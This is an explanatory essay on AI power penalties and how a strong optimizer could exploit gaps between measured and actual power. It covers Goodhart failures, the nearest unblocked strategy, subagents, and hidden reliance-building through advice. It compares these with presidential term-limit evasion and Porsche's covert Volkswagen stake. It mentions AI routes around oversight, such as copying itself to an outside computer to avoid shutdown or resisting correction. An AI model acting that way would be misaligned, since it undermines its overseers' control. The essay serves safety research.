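# Strong optimization against the gap between measured and actual power

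## What a power penalty measures and how a strong optimizer could get round it

A power penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score in proportion to a measure of its power. AI safety researchers have discussed such penalties since at least 2016 as a way to get useful work from a capable system without letting it gain more influence than the work requires. The concern is that money, access, allies and continued operation help with almost any goal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. If designers get the goal slightly wrong, their system could therefore score better by resisting correction.

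The difficulty is in measuring power. Actual power is an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, by any means. Measured power is the number the penalty computes to stand for it, and the gap is the difference between the two. A strong optimizer searches a very large set of plans, using little computation on each, and picks the one that scores best. If some plan would give the agent a lot of actual power but little measured power, the optimizer is likely to find it.

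People who face legal limits on their power look for similar plans, but their search is limited, and evasion takes money and time and damages their reputation. A limit that works well enough against people may therefore fail against a more thorough search. How badly it fails depends on what the measure leaves out and how easy it is to search.

### The penalized objective

In its general form the objective is

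score = task reward − λ × measured power

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the designers choose. With λ at zero, power costs the agent nothing. With λ very large, the agent does best by achieving very little. In between, it takes on more power only where the extra task reward covers the charge.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) illustrates a power penalty with a small game. The penalty applies to the power that other agents hold over the learner, not the learner's own, but the objective has the same form. A player can choose X, which earns 3 with a cooperative partner but 0 with a hostile one, or Y, which earns 2 whatever the partner does. X therefore gives the partner 3 units of power over the player, and Y gives none. With a penalty weight of λ, X scores 3 − 3λ and Y scores 2, so the player switches to Y once λ passes one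 third. This threshold depends on measuring power correctly. If a faulty measure put the partner's power under X at 1 instead of 3, the player would stay with X until λ reached 1.

Turner measures an agent's own power using auxiliary goals, which nobody asks the agent to pursue and which serve only to show how able it has become. For each one, the designers estimate the agent's attainable utility, which is the score it could expect on that goal if it pursued the goal as well as possible from now on. They compare this with a baseline, the score the agent could have expected if it had done nothing. The method, called attainable utility preservation, penalizes losses of ability as well as gains. A penalty aimed only at power would count only the gains as measured power. A robot that picks up a master key could now do better at many of these goals, so the penalty applies before it opens any doors.

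An older candidate is empowerment, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) considered penalizing. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and the future state of its surroundings, or roughly how much difference, in bits, its choices can make. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and giving it a key would increase it. The aim was to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do harm, as well as to stop it from doing harm. For example, Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

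Both numbers are meant to measure something that has no natural unit. Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), take the key aspect of power to be the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines having power as keeping the ability to make outcomes different, and shows why this is hard to put on a single scale. One position is clearly at least as powerful as another if it allows every future that the other allows, but in many pairs neither position does. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options that the other lacks. To rank them, somebody has to add information, such as a list of goals and how much each one counts.

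Reasonable measures therefore agree about the clear cases but can disagree about the rest. This means an agent could evade the penalty even if the designers made no outright mistake, by switching from a position that scores high on the measure to one that scores low but serves its purpose equally well.

### Uncounted, underweighted and credited elsewhere

The plainest failure is a channel of influence that the measure does not count at all. (A channel is one route by which an agent can affect outcomes, such as money, votes, persuasion or a machine it has built.) Oberman supplies a good example in a model of an adviser that can only talk. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. After each message it changes by the rule

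new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser can raise ε with messages that recommend exactly what the person was about to do anyway. Such a message changes nothing that day, so a check that scores each message by how far it shifts behaviour reads zero every time. Suppose, for illustration, that reliance never fades and that every message has an η of 0.1. Ten harmless messages then take ε from zero to about 0.65.

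The incentive to do this can appear suddenly. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. The omission can be partly repaired. Oberman proves that an outside limit on ε bounds how much a person can lose of what they could guarantee on their own, though it does not recover value that the adviser has already steered away. Applying such a limit would require measuring reliance in real people, which is much harder than scoring messages one at a time.

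A measure can also give a channel the wrong weight. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. The agent can only press it or not, so the button adds at most one bit of empowerment, the same limit as for a desk lamp's switch. The measure can overcount too. If somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, empowerment reaches its maximum, although the effect on the world is trivial. Such an overcount gives the agent no hidden power, but it raises the penalty on harmless plans and so tilts the search towards plans whose power the measure undercounts.

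A measure can also register power correctly but attribute it to something other than the agent. Turner's measure covers only what this particular agent could achieve. If the agent builds a subagent, a separate machine or program that acts in its place, the new abilities belong to the subagent and the agent's own score may not change. According to the review *Low impact agency* (2023), a subagent can bypass a measure that discourages the agent from gaining abilities, but not one that discourages the agent from losing them. Measures that compare states of the world, regardless of whose abilities have changed, do not have this particular weakness.

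A power penalty can lead to harm even when measured power matches actual power. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for having options might smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Its measured and actual power would both fall, as intended.

### Limits that other people enforce

A cap is a legal or institutional limit, enforced by others, on how much power a person or organization may hold. Like a penalty, it needs a measure, such as years in office or a percentage of shares, and people who want more power than the cap allows will study that measure for loopholes. But a court, regulator or electorate can reinterpret the rule after seeing how someone has exploited it.

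Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, develop this contrast from the economics and law of contracts. Contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". But a contract also has implied terms, supplied by courts, employers and ordinary manners, which a reward function lacks. Because of these terms, a worker paid for each box carried across a room walks round a vase in the path, even if the contract does not mention vases. A robot with the same payment written into its reward function has no such terms to consult, and its highest-scoring route may go straight through the vase.

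A penalty computed inside the objective is in the same position as the robot. Amodei and colleagues describe the reward function as a static object that cannot respond to attempts to game it. Designers can correct an objective after they see bad behaviour, and Turner describes specification as a repeated game of this kind. But the correction comes between rounds, which is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible or gained the means to prevent the change.

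Penalties have some advantages over caps. A penalty applies to every plan the agent evaluates, including plans no inspector would have discovered, and it needs no trial or proof. It may also be stricter than a cap against power that it measures well.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that strong incentives on a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that can't be measured. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, will spend more time on test preparation. The same logic suggests that making the penalty stricter by raising λ discourages power that the measure counts but also makes power that it misses relatively more attractive.

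### Goodhart's law

Low measured power is a proxy for low actual power. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing that matters. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law now refers to the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. The examples about power here are invented.

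| Variant | What goes wrong | An example about power |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the best proxy score also selects for favourable errors | Of a thousand plans, the one with the lowest measured power is probably one that the measure underrates |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values | A small budget usually means little influence, but an agent that runs a huge operation on no budget probably lives on favours |
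| Causal | Someone changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal | An agent moves its money into a trust that it still directs, and its recorded wealth falls |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims exploits the proxy, knowing that the regulator relies on it | An agent lends out its server accounts the day before the auditors count them |

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the four tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Optimization pressure means how far a search or a training process has moved behaviour towards a high proxy score. If the order is right, a penalty that passes its tests under light pressure has been tested only against the failures that appear early. Demski and Garrabrant also explain that adversarial failure can arise without an outside enemy, because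 a large and rich enough space of plans contains some that work against the measure, and a powerful search can find them.

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection has some force for power penalties, since moving money into a trust could be classed as causal for its mechanism or adversarial for its motive.

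Motive may matter less than it seems to. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier research on proxies and reports the shared finding that the gap between a proxy and what it stands for widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. On that view, an agent can end up with power without wanting it, as long as power helps with its task and the measure misses some forms of power.

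A widening gap does not always mean that the original goal suffers, though. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, and ask what happens to G as M gets very large. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, G rises by a fixed fraction of the increase in M. That fraction is two thirds when goal and error are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the error. The correlation between M and G still sinks towards zero among the highest scores, but the goal keeps improving, and they call this case benign. The outcome changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. In their example, where large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, maximizing M drives G to its minimum.

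The mathematics applies only loosely to power penalties. For one thing, an agent's power cannot fall below zero. But it does show that a penalty's effectiveness depends on how the measure's errors are distributed across plans. A penalty will work less well than its designers hoped but still do some good if the measure is slightly wrong about most plans, whereas a strong optimizer may end up with a plan the measure is wildly wrong about if there are a few of those.

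### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains more specifically how a search finds the hole in his article *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. The nearest unblocked strategy is the plan most like a forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover.

The argument describes a cycle. A system's best available plan for achieving its objective is one that its programmers find unacceptable. They add a penalty term that rules the plan out, and the system chooses a harmless one instead. Later the system learns more about the world or gains computing power, so it can consider more plans. Its new best plan closely resembles the forbidden one, changed just enough to avoid the penalty. The programmers add another term, and the cycle repeats.

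Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Then it works out that it could give people heroin, and the programmers penalize that. It moves on to cocaine, then to research on a drug that is not yet on the list. When the programmers penalize all psychoactive drugs, the system considers building a separate machine to administer them, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign to persuade the public to take heroin. Each patch blocks the plan that prompted it. The story ends badly because the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit before it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

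The same could happen with power. If a penalty covers an agent's bank balance, the agent might use a company that somebody else owns on paper. Once the penalty covers companies too, the agent could rely on favours that people owe it, and after that on customers who cannot manage without it.

Yudkowsky states three preconditions. First, the system must choose plans for their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours its neighbours. Second, the domain must be rich, with so many neighbouring plans that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they want. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody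 has to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win.

The second and third conditions plainly hold for power in the world at large, where new channels keep appearing and nobody has an exact definition. The first is more open to dispute. In a comment beneath the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone would build a maximizer with a list of exceptions attached, because the design looks so hopeless, and others question whether trained systems search like this at all. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably maximize something over a rich space at some point, whatever their designers had in mind. (His own preference is for systems that may use only approved kinds of plan.)

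He also cites human behaviour, though he writes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. Some people expect no punishment for keeping to the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit, and when the law rules out a profitable strategy, they very often move to a similar one that barely complies. These cases show that the pattern occurs in practice, among optimizers far weaker than the ones he has in mind.

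Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. For the agent's performance to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D ÷ p bits of information about what the designers really want. Here p is the average chance, across the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, calculated for the outcome where that average is highest. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse relative to the threshold. The bound involves dividing by p because any one safe outcome may be out of reach, so the designers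 need a contingency list with something like 1/p entries.

Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers used. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 (strictly, its average plus half a standard deviation), D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designers must supply 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes and no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible quantities by supposing that a single outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes. A power penalty relies on this kind of generalization, since it is meant to rule out many bad outcomes with one term.

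The same work also shows that if a constraint keeps the agent close enough to a safe default policy, then under a mild condition, some proxy carrying very little information still makes the agent do better than the default. So a measure can be good enough for a limited search even if it would fail under a thorough one.

### A model with a search cost

Yudkowsky predicts that the optimizer will find a neighbouring plan. We can't tell from his argument how much power that plan would deliver, or whether finding it would be worth the effort. A small model with invented numbers can help illustrate these questions.

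An agent has ten channels of influence, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. The designers measure the largest ones first, and the penalty is heavy enough that the agent avoids every measured channel. Finding and using an unmeasured channel takes a fixed effort, measured in the same units, so the agent uses only channels worth more than that effort. One evader needs 3.5 per channel, roughly like a person who has to hire lawyers and risk their reputation. The other needs 0.5 and represents a strong optimizer. The table gives the power each obtains, before subtracting the effort.

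| Channels the penalty covers | Evader paying 3.5 per channel | Evader paying 0.5 per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9 | 15 |
| Top six | 4 | 10 |
| Top seven | 0 | 6 |
| Top eight | 0 | 3 |
| Top nine | 0 | 1 |

With the top five covered, the first evader uses only the two channels worth 5 and 4, while the second uses all five that remain. A richer measure, one that counts more channels or counts them more accurately, helps against both. Once the penalty covers seven channels, the first evader, for which searching takes more effort, finds nothing left that is worth the search. The second keeps finding something until the measure is complete, although it gets only 3 out of 55 once eight channels are covered. If the world looks like this, designers need a measure that catches the large channels, but it does not have to be perfect.

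In the model, power adds up across channels, so losing one means losing its share of the total. Suppose instead that the channels are substitutes. The agent has a single goal, and any one of the ten channels can achieve it, the best at 100% efficiency, the next at 98%, and so on down to 82% for the worst. The agent then needs only one channel that the penalty doesn't measure. If the penalty measures the best five, the agent uses the sixth and keeps 90% of its power. If it measures any nine, the agent still keeps at least 82%, and it loses that remaining power only when the tenth is measured too.

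The need to search also gives much less protection in this case, because the evader has to search only once, not once per channel. If full power is worth 55, as before, then 82% of it is worth about 45, and losing 3.5 to the search deters nobody. A person with ordinary resources would accept that loss as readily as a strong optimizer would, if they could find the one open channel.

Richer measures therefore help much more when channels add up than when they replace one another. Real cases will mix the two, and the balance probably depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants a dominant share of a market gains from every additional customer and dollar, so its channels mostly add up. An agent that only has to avoid shutdown may need to copy itself to just one outside computer or win over one person with the right password. For that agent, the number of measured channels is weak evidence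 of safety. A better test is to block the routes it is known to use and see how often it still succeeds.

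## Presidents and term limits since 2000

A presidential term limit restricts a president's power by capping time in office. Countries adopt one because a president who stays for many years can fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees and becomes hard to beat at elections. Years in office are an unusually clear proxy for that influence, since anyone can tell when a president's time is up. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, in *Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), thought that this clarity very likely makes the limits easier to enforce.

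Term limits also make evasion easier to study because they bar presidents from the obvious way of staying in power, which is standing for election again. Outsiders can then see how many presidents stay anyway and how they do it.

### Sixty attempts

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which an incumbent's last permitted term ran out before a cut-off in August 2018. A president who got past one limit and later met another is counted twice. For each country, they used news reports and earlier scholarship to write a memo on whether the president tried to stay, what method he used and, if he failed, why. Everyone who tried was a man.

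The researchers counted an amendment bill or a court case as an attempt, but not talk alone. For vaguer proposals, they asked whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused unrest. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due in parliament, and they counted that as a failed attempt. They did not count Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term, though it provoked large protests.

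Since 2000, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office, and outside the world's strongest democracies about half did. There were sixty attempts in 234 cases, which is closer to a quarter, so the one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who left office early. Forty of the attempts succeeded. According to Versteeg and colleagues, all of these presidents used the constitution's procedures, or at least claimed to, rather than ignoring it outright.

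The table lists each attempt once, under its main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | What the president needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | A large majority in parliament, a referendum, or both |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | An occasion for writing one |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Judges who will go along |
| Install a successor he can control | 6 | 2 | A successor who keeps obeying |
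| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | Enough instability to make the delay credible |

Presidents sought an amendment in two thirds of the attempts, probably because it gives them the firmest legal footing, but nearly 40% of those attempts failed. This failure rate doesn't make amendment a worse method than the others, because presidents choose the method that suits their position. All sixteen amendments that would have abolished the limit passed, while eleven of the fifteen that would only have added a term failed, probably because the presidents who tried to abolish the limit were more powerful.

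The perfect record of new constitutions includes Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, even though he lost the election. He persuaded a court in 2012 that his earlier term did not count and stood again, but was defeated partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

### A successor in Russia and an amendment in Burkina Faso

When Vladimir Putin's second term ended in 2008, the Russian constitution barred him from a third in a row. He endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became prime minister. The limit counts only years as president, so his next four years did not count toward it. Observers still judged him more influential than Medvedev, pointing to the government's handling of the war in Georgia and the financial crisis. He returned to the presidency in 2012, after the term had grown from four years to six, and won again in 2018. Two years later he proposed constitutional changes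 that were very likely meant to keep him in power after 2024, according to Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020).

Unlike most presidents, Putin had a constitution that let him return after a gap and a successor who stayed loyal. Daniel arap Moi, who had ruled Kenya since 1978, was less fortunate in 2002. He picked Uhuru Kenyatta, a man in his early forties with little political experience, as his successor because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of the ruling party, angry that Moi had passed them over, joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost. By the time Kenyatta became president in 2013, he and Moi were no longer allies.

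A human successor is an unreliable way to keep power because he has ambitions of his own, and so do the people he is promoted over. A machine that an AI agent builds to act for it might have none. The figure of two successes in six may be too low, because Versteeg and colleagues counted a successor as evasion only if people in the country widely believed he was easy to control. A more discreet arrangement would not appear in their data.

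Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who took power in a coup in 1987, avoided term limits twice before a third attempt failed. The constitution of 1991 allowed him two seven-year terms, but parliament removed that limit in 1997. When a new limit of two five-year terms was introduced in 2000, Compaoré argued successfully that it did not cover his earlier years, and he won again in 2005 and 2010. His last permitted term was due to end by 2015, so he sought another amendment and seemed to have enough votes in parliament to pass it without a referendum.

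Several of Compaoré's prominent allies left in 2014 to found an opposition party, and tens of thousands of people protested. Protesters burned down the parliament building, the amendment never passed, and the army made Compaoré resign after 27 years in power.

Public resistance of this kind explains twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. Versteeg and colleagues give two reasons why presidents don't anticipate it. People living under an authoritarian government often hide what they think of it, so a president can easily overestimate his own popularity. And an amendment is a scheduled public event, which gives students, churches, unions and rival parties something to unite against. Four of the twelve presidents backed down quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents, and caused serious unrest.

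### Finding a method and carrying it out

The previous section's model, in which the evader has to search for channels, used a single measure for the difficulty of finding and using each one. For presidents, almost all of the difficulty is in using a channel.

Presidents can easily find a method for evading term limits. The sixty attempts used only five methods, each with well-known precedents. Lawyers in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia all argued that term limits violate a human right to take part in politics, and won in 2009, 2015 and 2017. Versteeg and colleagues also cite a scheme for keeping an American president in power for up to sixteen years by trading places with the vice president, which Akhil Amar, a law professor at Yale, published in an online magazine in 2008. But a president using it would still need a partner willing to hand back the presidency and voters willing to elect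 the pair.

The clearest case is Álvaro Uribe of Colombia. In 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum that would have let him seek a third term. The judges said that so large a change to the constitution required a constituent assembly, which left that route open to him. Some reports put his approval rating at 90%, yet he stepped down. An assembly is harder to control than a legislature. When Robert Mugabe called an assembly in Zimbabwe, it produced the country's first presidential term limits.

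Evo Morales of Bolivia was able to use another way around term limits when one failed. A new constitution took effect in 2009, and in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his term under the old one did not count toward the limit. In 2016 he asked voters to approve a further term and narrowly lost. The following year the court removed the limit altogether, which allowed him to run again despite losing the referendum.

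These cases suggest that a strong optimizer's skill at searching for methods would help it little where the methods are already public and the hard part is winning over legislators, soldiers and voters. That skill would help much more if there were easy methods that no president has thought of. The survey can't show whether such methods exist, because it includes only what somebody noticed.

It is also unclear how many presidents the limits deterred. About two thirds of those who reached the end of their term left on time. Some may have left because they expected an attempt to stay to fail, but others may have wanted to retire or believed in rotating power. Versteeg and colleagues point out that nobody has yet separated the effect of the limits from those other motives.

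### Courts as helpers

Courts can reinterpret a cap to prevent evasion, but they have more often reinterpreted term limits to help presidents evade them. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30% of successful evasions.

Nicaragua's Supreme Court held in 2009 that barring President Daniel Ortega from re-election would cause his "political death". Bolivia's court concluded that the drafters of the constitution had not really wanted term limits, although they had written them into four articles. In Burundi, Pierre Nkurunziza argued that his first term did not count because parliament, not the voters, had elected him. The Constitutional Court agreed shortly after its vice president fled the country, citing death threats.

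Presidents gain control over the courts, among other things, by staying in office, so the body that enforces the term limit may already be under their influence when they reach it. Niger's Constitutional Court resisted in 2009, ruling against a referendum that would have given President Mamadou Tandja three more years. He dismissed the judges, appointed new ones, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway. A coup removed him in February 2010. Tandja had taken emergency powers without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no president ignored the constitution outright.

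Versteeg and colleagues conclude that only Colombia's court has stopped an attempt, which slightly overstates their own evidence. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, which hears final appeals from Guyana, rejected a challenge to term limits brought on behalf of a former president. It is a regional court, so no single government controls it. The other exception, in Guatemala, involved a richer rule.

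### Stricter rules

Guatemala's constitution bars a president's close relatives, by blood or marriage, from running to succeed him. In 2011 Sandra Torres, the wife of President Álvaro Colom, announced that she would run and that the couple were divorcing. The Supreme Court treated the divorce as a way around the rule and kept her off the ballot. The broader rule helped here because a limit on the president's own terms would have missed the influence he might have kept through his wife.

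It would not have covered Medvedev, though, who was not related to Putin. A rule against successors whom the president controls would cover both cases, but nobody could verify a breach by counting. Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance stopped far more attempts than courts did, and resistance is easier to organize when the breach is obvious. A more accurate measure of presidential power could therefore be harder to enforce.

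Making the ban permanent would also strengthen it, and would have stopped Putin from returning to the presidency in 2012. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, nevertheless recommend that many countries use the weaker kind of limit, which bans only consecutive terms. They argue that presidents will leave more readily if they can hope to come back, and that the interval gives rival politicians time to grow stronger. Russia supports the first claim but does not fit the second well, because Putin kept control during the interval.

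Many countries have instead made the limit harder to amend. Rwanda requires three quarters of each chamber and a referendum to change it. In 2015 its parliament approved an amendment that could keep President Paul Kagame in office until 2034, and 98.9% of voters supported it. Markus Böckenförde, in Verfassungsblog's *The No-Benefit-Rule’s Struggle for Survival* (2026), writes that in Africa special majorities, extra referendums and unamendable clauses "have not had the desired effect". The Republic of Congo got around its unamendable clauses in 2015 by adopting a new constitution. Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress for an amendment, so he held a referendum to set up an assembly that wrote a new constitution. High thresholds can also work in favor of a president who has already evaded the limit. In Togo, where amendments need four fifths of the legislature, the threshold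 has obstructed efforts to restore term limits.

A legislature's voting procedure may matter as well as the size of the president's majority. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines how compliance with term limits depends on whether the two chambers vote on amendments jointly or separately. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds, and the president has 220 of 300 votes in the lower house but only 50 of 100 in the senate. The amendment would pass a joint vote with 270 of 400, but it would fail in the senate if the chambers voted separately.

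Separate votes also take longer, which gives opponents time to organize. In 2017, after Paraguay's Senate approved an amendment to allow presidential re-election, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building. President Horacio Cartes then gave up his plan to run again, and Congress voted the amendment down.

Neither voting rule does much to stop a president who dominates the whole legislature. El Salvador's single chamber voted 57 to 3 in July 2025 to allow indefinite re-election, according to ConstitutionNet's *From Term Limits to No Limits*.

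Under Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution, an amendment that lengthens a term does not apply to anyone who has already held the office. This "no-benefit rule" removes the incumbent's reason to seek such an amendment. To stop a president from simply repealing the rule, the drafters required two amendments in succession, the first with a referendum. Liberia also has a no-benefit rule, which according to Böckenförde has held for 40 years.

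In Zimbabwe, President Emmerson Mnangagwa's government amended the constitution to lengthen terms from five years to seven. Rather than look for a loophole, it applied the change to Mnangagwa "notwithstanding" the no-benefit rule. The Zimbabwean's *Man launches fresh Constitutional Court bid to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the amendment by 75 votes to 4, with some opposition senators in favour. It became law in July 2026. Böckenförde calls this ignoring the constitution and knows of only one African precedent, in Egypt in 2019. Both cases came after the survey's cut-off, so they do not contradict its finding about the earlier attempts, but they show that presidents do not always try to appear to follow the constitution.

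The rule may still work. Böckenförde argues that because the breach is explicit, it gives judges clear grounds to strike the amendment down, and Zimbabwe's Constitutional Court has ruled against the government on amendments before. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports that the court reserved judgment in two challenges on 18 November 2026. *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026), also from allAfrica, reports that it postponed two challenges a week later. The amendment moves the next general election from 2028 to 2030 and has members of parliament choose the president, so unless the court strikes it down, voters will not decide whether Mnangagwa stays.

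## Ownership rules: Porsche's stake in Volkswagen and the US television cap

Control of a company is harder to measure than a president's years in office, because someone can arrange to obtain shares, or to run a business, without owning them. By October 2008 the sports car maker Porsche had tied up nearly a third of Volkswagen's voting shares through contracts that German disclosure rules did not count, on top of the shares it owned. In the United States, a limit on how many households one owner's television stations could reach counted some of those households as half a household each.

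The German rules let an investor buy as much of a company as it liked, but it had to announce its stake each time the stake crossed one of a series of thresholds. Porsche was therefore avoiding publicity, not a limit on ownership. Publicity would probably have made the shares more expensive, since a share price tends to rise once the market knows that somebody wants to buy the whole company.

### What the disclosure rules counted

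In 2008, German law required investors to report when they held 3% of a company's voting shares, and again at 5%, 10% and further steps up to 75%. They also had to report contracts that gave them the right to acquire 5% or more. The law firm briefing *Germany to Ban "Stealth Takeover" Strategies* (Gibson Dunn, 2011) explains why cash-settled options escaped both requirements.

An ordinary call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at an agreed price, the strike price. With a cash-settled call, the seller instead pays the holder the difference between the market price and the strike price. The holder never has a right to acquire the share, so lawyers and BaFin, the German financial regulator, widely agreed that there was nothing to report.

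### How the options led to shares

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Porsche holds a cash-settled call with a strike price of €100 and the share rises to €150. The bank that sold the option pays Porsche €50. Porsche adds €100 and buys a share on the market, so it has in effect paid €100 for the share, leaving aside the cost of the option.

That fixes the price but doesn't guarantee that anyone will sell. The bank's hedging makes a sale likely, in four steps:

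1. The bank will owe money if the share rises, so it buys one share for each option it has sold. Its gain on the shares then covers the payment.
2. While the option runs, the bank keeps those shares off the market.
3. When the option ends, the bank no longer needs them. If it holds a great many, selling them all at once would push the price down and leave it with a loss.
4. The obvious buyer is the company that bought the options, which wants the shares and has just received cash towards them.

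Porsche could not demand the shares at any point. Gibson Dunn's view is that the banks were nevertheless likely to offer them.

*Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the details from court records. Porsche dealt with Maple Bank, the German arm of a Canadian financial group, which bought Volkswagen shares as a hedge and then exchanged them with other banks for options and futures. No bank reported a stake above 4.9%, and Allen and colleagues put the banks' disclosure threshold at 5%. Hedging Porsche's whole position this way would have taken at least seven banks, but the rules did not add their holdings together or connect them to Porsche.

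None of this took much searching. Porsche used eight option strategies between 2005 and 2009, but they were mostly variations on one contract, and another German company was using a similar one at the same time.

### October 2008

In July 2005 the leading members of the families that controlled Porsche met in secret and authorized the purchase of 80% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares. But in September 2005 Porsche told the market that it wanted only about 20%. In 2007 it announced a move to up to 31%, which required it to make an offer to all the other shareholders. It made the lowest offer the law allowed, and the bid failed. On 10 March 2008 it denied reports that it was aiming for 75%, although its shares and options together had already passed 61%.

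In a press release on Sunday 26 October 2008, *Porsche heads for domination agreement*, Porsche SE revealed its full position in Volkswagen, which was 42.6% in shares and 31.5% in cash-settled options, or 74.1% in all. Allen and colleagues calculate that this left few shares for anyone else.

| Where Volkswagen's ordinary shares were | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Owned by Porsche | 42.6% |
| Matched by Porsche's options, with banks holding shares as a hedge | 31.5% |
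| Owned by the state of Lower Saxony | 20.3% |
| Left to trade | 5.6% |

Short sellers had borrowed and sold about 13% of the shares, hoping to buy them back later for less. They now needed more than twice as many shares as were available. The price rose from €211 at Friday's close to more than €1,005 on Tuesday, which briefly made Volkswagen the most valuable listed company in the world. On Wednesday Porsche said it would close out options covering up to 5% of the shares, which freed some shares for the short sellers to buy. By the end of the year the price had fallen to €250. Allen and colleagues estimated that the short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche made €6 billion or more.

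Porsche SE said it made the announcement to let short sellers settle their positions "without rush and without facing major risks". Allen and colleagues argue that the announcement was market manipulation by a company close to insolvency. Porsche had also sold put options on more than half of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, which obliged it to pay out if the share price fell. The price fell by 41% in the week before the announcement, and Allen and colleagues estimate that Porsche's options lost €15.7 billion in value that week, when its book equity was under €17 billion. The press release did not mention the puts. Prosecutors later pursued two executives for market abuse but did not obtain a conviction on that charge.

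The gap in the rules was easy to find and cost little to use, but a position that large nearly ruined Porsche. The hard part was carrying out the plan, as it was for most of the presidents who tried to stay past their terms.

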